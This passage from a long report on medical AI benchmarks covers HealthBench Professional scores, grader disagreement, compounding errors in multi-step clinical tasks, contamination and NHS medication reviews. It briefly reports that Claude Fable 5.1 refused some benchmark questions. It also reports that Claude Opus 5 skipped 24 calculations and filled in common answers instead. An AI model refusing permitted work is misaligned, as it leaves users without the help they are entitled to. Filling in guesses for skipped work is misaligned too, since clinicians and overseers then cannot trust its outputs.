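Progress looks quite different on HealthBench Professional, where three versions of GPT-5 scored within about two points of one another and the next three models added 16.6 points. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, a page that collects published results, lists 46.2% for GPT-5, 45.9% for GPT-5.2 and 48.1% for GPT-5.4. These are probably adjusted scores, since OpenAI introduced the adjustment with this benchmark. OpenAI's system card gives adjusted scores of 51.8% for GPT-5.5,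 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the raw score rose from 57.2% to 68.2% while average answer length fell from 3,818 to 3,185 characters, so longer answers don't explain the recent gains. Between the same two models, the adjusted score on the original HealthBench rose by only 1.8 points. OpenAI also reports that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on its private tests much better than gains on the original HealthBench have. That is a good reason to follow the newer benchmark, although outsiders can't check the private results.

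The launch table for GPT-6 Astra puts other companies' models in the same range. All of its HealthBench Professional scores include the length adjustment.

| Model | Adjusted score at launch |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI reported the higher score of 64.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 22 September, after correcting a misconfigured test. That is still far below the 97.6% the model scored on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Claude Fable 5, but OpenAI used answers from Claude Opus 5 for the questions Fable 5.1 refused, so the score doesn't reflect Fable 5.1 alone.

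Scores can also rise without a new general model. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals, at 59.0%, about 11 points above GPT-5.4. It lists MDIA at 62.7%.

*Cura 1T* (2026) shows that training aimed at the criteria can have a similar effect. Its developers began with a general model, Kimi-K2.6, which scored 50.3% on HealthBench Professional and 22.2% on Hard. Most of the points it lost were for leaving out things the physicians wanted, and few were penalties. Choosing the best of several answers barely helped, because the model left out the same kinds of material every time and its best answer was usually close to its average.

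The developers then trained it on examples that corrected these omissions. Scores rose to 60.1% on HealthBench Professional and 33.2% on Hard, but some answers became much worse, so they discarded that version. For the next attempt, they removed boilerplate copied from medical charts, improved the examples and shortened the training. The final model scored 66.2% and 36.8%, respectively.

Further training raised the same model's score by 15.9 points, which suggests that existing models could earn many of the points they now miss. The gain also makes the scores harder to interpret, because training may teach a model to include information it already had. An answer that mentions the daily maximum is more useful to a parent, even if the model could have supplied that figure before the training.

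### How much the scoring can change the result

Different testers can report very different scores for the same model.

| Model and test | First score | Second score | Gap | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Professional | 73.4% (Anthropic) | 56.4% (OpenAI) | 17.0 points | Tester, length adjustment |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hard | 33.1% (OpenAI) | 41.2% (*KMed-31B Technical Report*) | 8.1 points | Tester, reasoning switched off in the second |
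| GPT-5.5, Professional | 57.2% (OpenAI) | 51.8% (OpenAI) | 5.4 points | Length adjustment |
| GPT-6 Astra, Professional | 63.4% (OpenAI) | 64.7% (OpenAI) | 1.3 points | Corrected configuration |

The gap for Claude Opus 5 is almost as large as the 18.5 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a year later. Comparing Anthropic's raw figure with OpenAI's adjusted ones would put Claude well ahead, but OpenAI's table puts it 7 points behind. Length alone would explain the gap only if Claude's answers averaged about 7,800 characters, more than twice the length of GPT-6 Astra's. That is possible, but other differences between the two tests may have contributed.

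Length explains almost none of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores. Both testers used the same adjustment for length, and the model's answers averaged about 1,700 characters in one test and 1,751 in the other. The score was 8.1 points higher with reasoning switched off, although that would usually be expected to lower it, so the judge or some other setting probably caused the gap. The gap is more than twice the 3.5 points that GPT-6 Astra gained over GPT-5.6 Sol on Hard.

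Judges can score the same reply differently because many criteria are open to interpretation. Suppose the reply about the child's medicine had said "no more than four doses in 24 hours". One judge might accept that as the daily maximum, while another might insist on an amount in milligrams. The criterion carries 7 of the 30 points, so their scores for the reply would differ by 23.3 percentage points. Averaging over thousands of criteria cancels out random disagreements, but it doesn't remove the difference if one judge is consistently stricter.

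GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both graded the MDIA system, and its score depended on the judge. When its developers gave it guidance on answer length, the score rose with one judge and fell with the other. If they had used only one judge, they could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the guidance helped.

Testers use different models to judge HealthBench answers. The original procedure used a GPT-4 model, and OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models on HealthBench Professional. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, lets the user choose the judge and defaults to GPT-4o mini. Fitting a curve to scores from several of these sources would mix changes in the models with changes in the grading. Testers can separate the two by saving old models' answers and regrading them with the new judge.

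### Developers that grade their own models

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, supplies the model that usually judges the answers, sells some of the models being tested and runs its competitors' models for its own comparisons. *MDIA* criticises OpenAI's paper on HealthBench Professional for giving only overall scores for competing models, without confidence intervals, individual answers, the judge's decisions or the full settings. Readers therefore can't rule out that some choice favoured one family of models. MDIA's developers also have an interest, since they were comparing their own system with ChatGPT for Clinicians.

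Because the conversations and criteria are public, other groups can repeat the test. *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 59.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8% for Claude Opus 5, both with reasoning switched off. OpenAI reported 60.5% and 56.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol leads in both sets of results, but by 1.3 points in the KMed report and 4.1 in OpenAI's. This supports using OpenAI's scores as rough measures of how good these models' answers are, but not as a reliable ranking of models a few points apart.

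Another independent source, Artificial Analysis, leaves HealthBench out of its health index. The index combines tests of medical knowledge, work with long records and software tools, and other abilities. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with a score of 58. This ranking doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because the two measure different work and the launch table doesn't include Claude Opus 5.5.

### What the comparison with physicians means

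When OpenAI launched HealthBench, it said its models already wrote better responses to the test's examples than experts did. On HealthBench Professional, physicians' answers scored 43.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, according to Wizwand. GPT-5 and every later OpenAI model in the series above scored higher.

The physicians' score is mostly useful for interpreting the scale. If competent doctors score 43.7%, the 35 points between a model's 64.7% and a perfect score don't measure how far the model is behind a doctor. Models have already passed the doctors' score, so it isn't a ceiling. But the criteria reward thorough written replies, so a doctor who answers a colleague's question in two accurate sentences may lose many points for omissions the colleague wouldn't have minded.

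OpenAI has also run a comparison judged by physicians rather than a model, described in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated the replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above those from both the physicians and older models. Its replies were less likely to miss warning signs, ignore the local health system or fail to ask for necessary information.

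This is stronger evidence than the rubric scores, because physicians judged the replies directly and the human writers weren't short of time. It supports the claims that models write better replies to this kind of message than physicians do and that the models' replies have improved. However, OpenAI chose the conversations and ran the study, and reviewers may have recognised a model's style. The task also didn't let physicians examine the patient or see how the patient responds to a question, as they could in a clinic.

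OpenAI also uses automatic monitors to look for possible factual problems in ChatGPT's replies about health. It reports that the share of replies with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. These replies came from real conversations, so developers can't have achieved the drop by training for a benchmark. However, the figure depends on how well the monitors detect errors, and they are unlikely to detect everything a physician would.

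### MentalHealthBench as a fresh test

OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released it on 23 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria decided in advance. The new one also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and people who are supporting someone else. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria. With a little over four criteria per conversation, fewer than half as many as in HealthBench, each of the judge's decisions tends to affect the score more.

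In an independent study, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut situations, such as a request for a story or role play about suicide. Models could soon reach near-perfect scores on a test made up mostly of obvious emergencies and still have these weaknesses.

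A new benchmark also reduces the risk of contamination. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) uses judges from several companies to grade models on HealthBench's mental health conversations, but those conversations have been public since 2025, and developers may have trained on them. GPT-6 Astra came out almost three weeks before MentalHealthBench, so it can't have learned the answers from the published version. OpenAI made both, however, and could still have trained the model on similar material. That concern is much smaller for other developers' models that were finished before 23 September, so their first scores are a useful baseline for measuring later progress.

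## Clinical tasks that take many steps

Looking after a patient usually takes a series of decisions, and one mistake can spoil the result even if the others are right. A doctor who sees someone with abdominal pain has to take a history, examine the abdomen, order tests, read the results, settle on a diagnosis and choose a treatment. Models score lower on tests that grade the whole series than on tests that grade single answers, partly because each extra step adds another chance of a mistake. Scores on long tasks can also climb quickly while examination scores hardly move, because small gains in accuracy at each step multiply across the series.

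### How errors compound

Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another. If every step must be right, the chance of completing the task is:

P = p^k

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 8 steps | 27 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 43% | 6% |
| 95% | 86% | 66% | 25% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

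The last column matches the average number of tool calls in a PhysicianBench task, although an agent can often waste a call and still complete the task.

A rise in accuracy from 95% to 99% adds only four points to an examination score, but the same rise in accuracy per step increases the success rate on an eight-step task by 26 points and triples it on a 27-step task. The longest task a model can complete half the time grows from about 14 steps to about 69. A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, can therefore grow much faster than its examination scores.

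The improvement removes about the same share of errors in single steps (80%) as in eight-step tasks (77%). Compounding across steps mostly makes progress easier to see when accuracy is already high.

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues) divides 135 hospital administrative tasks into 1,698 subtasks, or about 12.6 per task. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks agents' results, agents routinely complete 70% to 95% of the subtasks but far fewer whole tasks. If errors were independent and every task had the average number of subtasks, those rates would mean completing between 1% and 52% of the tasks.

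### Clustered and corrected errors

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model treats 100 patients who need eight steps each, and gets 95% of the steps right, making 40 errors in 800 steps. If every error falls on a different patient, 60 patients receive faultless care. If all the errors fall on the same five patients, 95 patients receive faultless care. If the errors are independent, the expected number is about 66, near the bottom of that range.

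Errors cluster partly because some patients are harder to treat, and partly because one error leads to another. A model that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion will probably order the wrong tests and suggest the wrong medicine. In an extreme case, a model might have a 99% chance of getting each step right until its first mistake, and then get every later step wrong. It would complete 92% of eight-step tasks, and on average 95.6% of its steps would be right. Someone who put 95.6% into the formula would predict that it completes only 70% of the tasks.

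A model can also correct its errors. If a model with 95% accuracy per step notices and repairs three in five of its mistakes before they matter, its effective accuracy is 98% and it completes 85% of eight-step tasks. Mistakes are easier to catch at some steps than at others. An unexpected laboratory result may prompt the model to reconsider a diagnosis, but nothing in the record may reveal that it forgot to ask about an allergy.

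Failures can cluster on particular tasks. Liu and colleagues ran their PhysicianBench tasks three times with each model. GPT-5.5 passed 46.3% of the tasks on an average run, 57.4% at least once and 28.0% all three times. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have passed about 85% at least once and 10% every time. Instead, it passed some tasks reliably and failed others on every run. Running the agent again would therefore add fewer passes than one would expect from the average score, and progress on the 42.6% of tasks it never passed probably requires a better model or better tools.

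### Examination cases scored as a whole

Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, tested language models on 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing examination. Each case describes a patient and asks two to four questions, often moving from diagnosis to treatment. A model passed a case only if it answered every question correctly. The researchers also calculated how many cases each model would pass if its errors were independent, using its accuracy on cases of the same length.

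| Model | Questions correct | Whole cases correct | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The predictions are within about three points of the results. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o by 6.4 points on questions and by 14.3 points on cases, as we would expect from compounding. Accuracy also rose more on cases than on questions between the 3-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, by 28.1 points compared with 15.2.

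The match is close partly because Cha and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, so a wrong diagnosis in one answer couldn't mislead the model in the next. A physician judged that later questions depended on earlier ones in 156 of the 189 cases, and a doctor would have carried any early mistake forward. The study therefore confirms that models can score high on individual questions while getting a smaller share of cases fully correct, but it can't show how a model's own mistakes affect its later answers.

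It also used models from 2024 and 2025. A model that answered 98% of such questions correctly, with errors independent of one another, would pass about 95% of these cases. Examination cases with two or three questions will soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, if they aren't already.

### Choosing what to ask for

Doctors have to find the relevant facts for themselves. In July 2026, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues) tested this skill in 32 models, using 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the first week in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request one item at a time, such as a blood count or a genetic test, before giving a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment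 plan.

The 32 models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for differential reasoning, which means weighing the other diseases that might explain the findings. All of them scored lowest on differential reasoning. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, found a similar pattern when it gave 21 models 29 cases in stages. The models were good at final diagnoses, but each one failed more than 80% of the time to give an adequate list of alternatives. A model may name the right disease in a typical case and still be poor at working out what else to rule out, which matters most in atypical cases.

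The models' requests for information fell from an average of 7.5 in the first round to 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. In the second round they still obtained about 57% of the information available, the same share as in the first, which makes that drop less worrying. In the third round the share fell to 26%, and several models asked for only one or two items and never saw the genetic results that determine treatment.

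Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that asking for more would have raised the scores, since a model that knows more haematology is also likely to know what to ask for. Among the 17 models that showed their full reasoning, 91% of the samples still passed a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, so a clinician who read only the model's explanation could easily find it convincing and not realise that a decisive test was missing.

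Models gave a wrong or only partly right first diagnosis in 323 instances, and in 111 of these (34%) the diagnosis was fully right by the end. About half of the diagnoses that were right in the first round no longer earned full marks in the third. Most of these hadn't become less accurate, but the last round required the exact subtype and risk group. A model that correctly updated its diagnosis from a bone marrow disorder to acute leukaemia could therefore still lose marks for an incomplete classification.

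Better models seem to recover more often from a poor first diagnosis, though the numbers are small. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its poor first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These differences count against the suggestion by Braitsch and colleagues that the weakness is a structural property of how language models handle incomplete information that arrives in sequence.

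Newer models also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.51 between recency and performance. Release date therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores (0.51 squared is 0.26), and the rest reflects other differences, such as size and training. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68.1%. The test doesn't cover models released in autumn 2026.

### Revising a judgement

Patients' conditions change, so a good early judgement can become a bad one. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (October 2026), Zeng and Zhang used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to test how models handle this. At several points in each patient's stay, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers compared estimates made from the patient's current state alone with estimates made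 when the model was also given its previous answer.

Giving the main model the previous answer made its estimate worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. It also rose in the seven other models tested, though in some by less than half a point.

The models did respond to new evidence. When the researchers altered the records to show a strong worsening in breathing, the main model's estimate of the risk rose by 45 points on average. An equally strong improvement lowered it by only 26 points. This is partly because a low estimate has little room to fall, but for moderate and strong changes a gap remained after the researchers accounted for this. A model with this bias could keep warning about a patient who is recovering.

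In another experiment, the researchers kept the evidence the same and changed only the previous estimate shown to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% shifted the new estimate by 26 percentage points. The researchers had made up these previous estimates. Some shift would have been reasonable if they had carried real information about the patient, as a colleague's opinion might. Misleading estimates increased the model's error, and telling it to consider the evidence first didn't solve the problem. When the researchers accepted only revisions that the breathing measurements supported, the accepted revisions were more reliable, but there were fewer of them.

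We can infer little about frontier models from these results. Zeng and Zhang tested open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the main one, with 8 billion, ranked patients by risk barely better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.545 without its previous answer and 0.541 with it. A model that could read the records well might rely less on its previous answer. The harm was smaller for larger models in two of the three families compared, but slightly greater in the third.

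### The same hospital's records in 2024 and 2026

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) is a useful baseline for measuring change. The study used the records of 2,400 patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder or part of the bowel. In one version of the test, the model received all the findings at once. In the other, it started with the patient's history and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it was ready to make a diagnosis.

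The 2024 models did badly at both. With all the information supplied, the three general models averaged 59% to 68%, while four doctors who read 80 of the cases averaged about 89%. When the models had to gather the information themselves, their averages fell by 11 to 13 points.

The models often failed at the basic task of classifying a laboratory result as low, normal or high, even when given its normal range. The best of them recognised 70% of the low results and 77% of the high ones. Changing the order of the findings changed one model's accuracy in diagnosing pancreatitis by 18 percentage points. Giving a model only the scan reports raised its accuracy in diagnosing gallbladder inflammation by as much as 18.5 points, because the other findings interfered with the diagnosis. Models also skipped necessary tests and tried to call tools that didn't exist.

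Hager and colleagues tested only models built on Meta's Llama 2 because the data agreement did not allow them to send records to outside companies. GPT-4 was already stronger, so the results probably understate what the best models of 2024 could do.

In November 2026, the same Munich group published a follow-up, *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues). They rebuilt the full-information version using a cleaner extract of the same hospital's records. They also made a new information-gathering test with 10,000 cases and 19 diagnoses, including heart attacks and pneumonia.

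| Model | Year | All information supplied | Model gathers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | 2024 | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST (70B) | 2024 | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2026 | 82.0% | 51.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 2026 | 90.4% | 83.6% |

The column with all information supplied allows a fairly direct comparison. A model with 2 billion parameters now beats the 70-billion-parameter models of 2024 by at least 14 points, and several models score about as well as the doctors. The comparison is inexact because the cleaner data itself improved some models' scores, and the doctors read only 80 cases from the original version. Contamination is less of a concern than with public examinations because researchers need approval to use the records.

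The last column doesn't allow the same comparison. In 2024 the models had to name the disease unaided, while the 2026 test gives them a list of 19 possible diagnoses. The list makes the test easier, but the test also covers more diseases and requires the agent to request specific items instead of whole blocks of notes. Even so, agents can now do this kind of work. Gemini 3.5 Flash requested an electrocardiogram or another heart study in 99.6% of heart attack cases, but in only 2% to 8% of cases involving the abdomen or skin.

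Models still sometimes make a diagnosis without ordering all the recommended tests. For pancreatitis, guidelines call for laboratory tests of inflammation, pancreatic enzymes and severity. Gemini 3.5 Flash obtained a result from every category in 94% of the cases examined, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 79%. When set to reason for longer, Flash Lite did so in only 47%, yet its overall diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.2%. In common emergencies, a scan report is often enough to make the diagnosis, so a model may still get it right after skipping a blood test. Skipping the test could still harm the patient, because the severity of pancreatitis affects the treatment.

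Both tests are also easier than the original doctors' work. The records contain only the medical tests those doctors chose to order, and discharge summaries tend to leave out findings and theories that led nowhere.

### Longer work with raw data

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Microsoft Research, gives agents a computer, raw medical data and a task to finish. The tasks include finding the errors in a hospital database with more than 800,000 rows, marking the tumour in an enormous microscope image, and building a program that predicts which patients will fall ill. An agent passes a task only if it solves it completely.

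The first version appeared in June 2026 with 54 tasks. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed about 42% of them, according to Sina's *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场* (2026). The same model completed 35% in different software, so the scores depend on the software as well as the model. A revised version in October had 75 tasks and included newer models.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 75 | Success rate |
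|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31 | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 50.7% |

The tasks changed between versions, so the difference between 42% and 57.3% doesn't measure progress. The October results do measure it, because older and newer models attempted the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 19 more tasks than Claude Opus 5, far more than chance would explain. GPT-6 Astra passed 12 more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only just statistically significant with 75 tasks and one attempt at each.

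The researchers also drop any category in which every agent passes every task, so the overall score overrepresents tasks that are still hard for agents.

Progress is uneven across that work. GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 tasks that involved building prediction programs, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed nine of ten on finding tumours in microscope images. No agent passed more than three of the ten tasks on CT scans or two of the ten on MRI. Agents opened the scans and looked at the relevant slices but still misread them. The cause may be weak visual recognition, the way the software displays the images, or difficulty keeping track of many slices, and each would need a different fix.

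Agents also fail more often when sessions are very long. In May, *CHI-Bench* (2026) tested 30 combinations of models and software on healthcare workflows such as prior authorisation, in which a clinic seeks an insurer's approval for treatment. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of the tasks when it did them separately. No agent passed all three attempts at more than 20% of the tasks, and the success rate fell to 3.8% when agents had to do all the tasks in one session.

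Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this sort with newer models. They asked 51 questions about patient records, first in five groups and then all together. Claude Opus 5 answered 48 correctly in groups but only 27 together. Its drop came more from unfinished work than from an accumulation of small mistakes, as it had skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from the examples it had received. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 41 to 37. Claude Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, avoided a drop by dividing the combined job among four subagents, which are separate model sessions that each handle a part, and got all 51 right both ways. Gains of this sort can arrive within one model generation and don't require new medical knowledge.

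## Whether higher scores mean better clinical ability

A higher benchmark score helps patients only if it reflects an ability that carries over to new cases, and only if people use that ability in ways that change care. Researchers test the first condition by changing the questions and seeing whether the score holds up. Testing the second requires observing doctors, patients or members of the public as they work with a model. Scores do reflect ability, but less closely than readers might assume from the headline figures. The evidence that patients benefit is weaker. Models have improved some of doctors' decisions, but one of the first randomised trials to measure patients' health found no significant gain.

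### Contamination

The simplest kind of contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a web page with a test's questions and answers. Questions can also get in less directly, through a revision site that rewords them, a forum where students argue about them, or practice questions that another model wrote in the same style. A developer who searches the training data for exact matches will miss the reworded versions.

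Suppose a model has memorised a share m of a test's answers and gets a share a of the remaining questions right. Its score will be:

score = m + (1 − m) × a

Contamination, where a model has memorised answers to test questions, is a particular problem for forecasters because it can create an upward trend as well as inflate individual scores. Copies of a public test tend to multiply over the years, so newer models have probably seen more of them. A model that would get 70% on new questions scores 76% if it has memorised a fifth of the answers, and a successor with the same ability that has memorised two fifths scores 82%.

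It probably can't explain all of the progress on examinations, because scores rose just as steeply on the restricted German questions.

### Shortcuts

A model can also get new questions right through shortcut learning, which means it has learned to rely on a clue that reliably goes with the right answer in the test but not in practice. Suppose a question describes a tall, thin young man with sudden chest pain and asks what his X-ray shows. The description alone suggests a collapsed lung, and if the test's writers nearly always make that the answer, a model can get these questions right while ignoring the image. It may then miss pneumonia in a real patient who fits the description.

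Removing the images is one way to look for shortcuts. If a model scores 80% on four-option questions with images and 60% without them, the text alone accounts for 35 of the 55 points it earned above chance. That isn't necessarily a fault, since doctors also draw on a patient's history. It is worrying when the answer depends on the image and the model answers confidently without it instead of pointing out that the image is missing.

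*Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, stress-tested frontier models by removing images and altering prompts. Newer models scored between 69 and 79 out of 100 in a public rerun available through the study's repository, so they can still improve on such tests.

Another approach is to change the answer options. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* describes an experiment that made "None of the above" the correct answer to questions in the style of the US licensing examination. Accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 85% to 60%. A model that had worked out the answer should notice that it was missing, while one that relied on recognising a familiar option would pick a wrong one. But the change also makes the questions harder, because the examinee has to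 rule out every other option, so people's accuracy would probably fall somewhat too.

### New questions in the style of MedXpertQA

Difficulty is just as hard to separate from contamination when testers write new questions. MedXpertQA, the public test of expert-level questions, also has a section with clinical images. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data and tests for AI developers, extended it with 200 multiple-choice questions covering 11 body systems. Mercor lists five models' scores on both the original and new questions.

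| Model | Original questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5% | 64.7% | 14.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8% | 64.1% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 62.7% | 20.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 62.1% | 12.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7% | 60.8% | 15.9 points |

Between the two sets, GPT-5.6 Sol's gain over GPT-5.4 shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from first place to third. A reader might conclude that half of the progress between the two GPT models wasn't real.

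Contamination could produce this pattern, since the original questions have been public since 2025, but it would have to be extensive. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 64.7% reflects its true ability on both sets, the formula above implies that it had memorised 42% of the original answers. The same calculation gives 32% for GPT-5.4 and 56% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. However, a model could also gain from training on similar questions without memorising any answers.

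The new questions may simply be harder. Test writers often discard drafts that current models find easy, which would lower every model's score even if none had seen the originals. More errors in the new answer key would also lower scores. Mercor could check for both problems by giving the two sets to doctors who had seen neither, or to a model whose training ended before MedXpertQA appeared. If that model also scored about 15 points lower on the new set, memorisation could hardly be the cause.

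With only 200 questions, it's also unclear how much the gain shrank. By the formula used for MedQA, the standard error of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 is about 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.6-point gain therefore runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 12, which includes both the original gain of 5.3 points and no gain at all. Distinguishing a 2.6-point gain from zero would take about 2,600 questions, or fewer if Mercor compared the two models' answers question by question.

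The drop is too big to be chance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it is roughly 8 to 21 points, allowing for the uncertainty from the 200 new questions. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to the models and how much is due to the questions. Mercor has a commercial interest in the answer, because developers have more reason to pay for new tests if the public ones look unreliable.

Models do even worse when a diagnosis depends on several images. On MedThinkVQA, a test by Yao, Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.9% and 57.2%.

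### How well scores predict clinical evaluations

If benchmark scores reflect clinical ability, models that do well on benchmarks should also do well in tests of clinical work. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, checked this with 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies that appeared between January 2023 and January 2025. MedQA was the best predictor of clinical performance, with a rank correlation of 0.59 (1 would mean that the two rankings of the models were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated). A model's MedQA rank therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in its clinical rank (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

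Even that may overstate how well MedQA predicts clinical performance, because 66% of the "clinical" evaluations were themselves multiple-choice. MedQA scores predicted results on board exam questions well. They were worse at predicting how well models handled clinical vignettes, answered patients' common questions, communicated with patients, managed their care overall or extracted information from text.

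Tests with no medical content were almost as predictive as MedQA. The correlation was 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, which tests coding. So much of MedQA's predictive power probably comes from separating generally strong models from generally weak ones. The sample ranged from small open models to GPT-4o, so they differed widely in ability. Today's leading models are nearly tied on MedQA, so we can't use it to predict which of them would be best in a clinic.

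A correlation across models also doesn't mean that raising a score improves clinical work. Training a model on thousands of exam-style questions may raise its MedQA score without improving its advice to patients.

Safety also seems only loosely related to benchmark scores. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, describes NOHARM, which tested 31 models on 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The models' safety was only moderately correlated with their scores on existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model.

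Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on knowledge tests but only 45% to 69% on tests of clinical practice. They concluded that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness.

That conclusion may be right, but the two ranges can't measure the gap because their scores have no common unit. The lower range includes a 60% rubric score on HealthBench and a 69.67% success rate on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in simulated patient records. The practice tests might also be harder. A fairer comparison changes only the format of the task. Gong and colleagues cite work of this sort, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when the models had to talk to a patient over several turns.

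### Medication reviews on NHS records

The NHS medication study shows how a model can score almost perfectly on one measure and still do much weaker work overall. It tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on the coded records of 277 patients, 206 of whom had a problem that needed action. An experienced clinician then judged whether the model had found the right problems and proposed the right changes.

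| What the model did for these 206 patients | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at least one problem | 206 | 100% |
| Identified all the problems correctly | 121 | 58.7% |
| Also proposed a fully correct change | 71 | 34.5% |

The model also correctly raised no issue for 59 of the 71 patients who had no problem. It would have scored 95.7% if tested only on whether each patient needed attention, but its whole review was right for 130 patients, or 46.9%.

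Many of the mistakes would be hard to find with exam questions. One woman was taking ramipril, a blood pressure medicine, in tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, because no single tablet contains the 3.75 mg she needed. The model treated this as an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. Another patient, a frail 80-year-old with heart and kidney disease, had come off four kinds of heart medicine nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them, which might have suited a younger patient. Its average score fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more, so a benchmark made of simple cases would have overstated its ability.

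The 46.9% could be too high or too low. The clinician saw the model's answers before judging them, which probably increased agreement. But the records contained no free-text notes, so the model couldn't have known about some patients' wishes or prognosis. A more capable model working from the same records would also lack this information. About 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it.

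### Doctors working with a model

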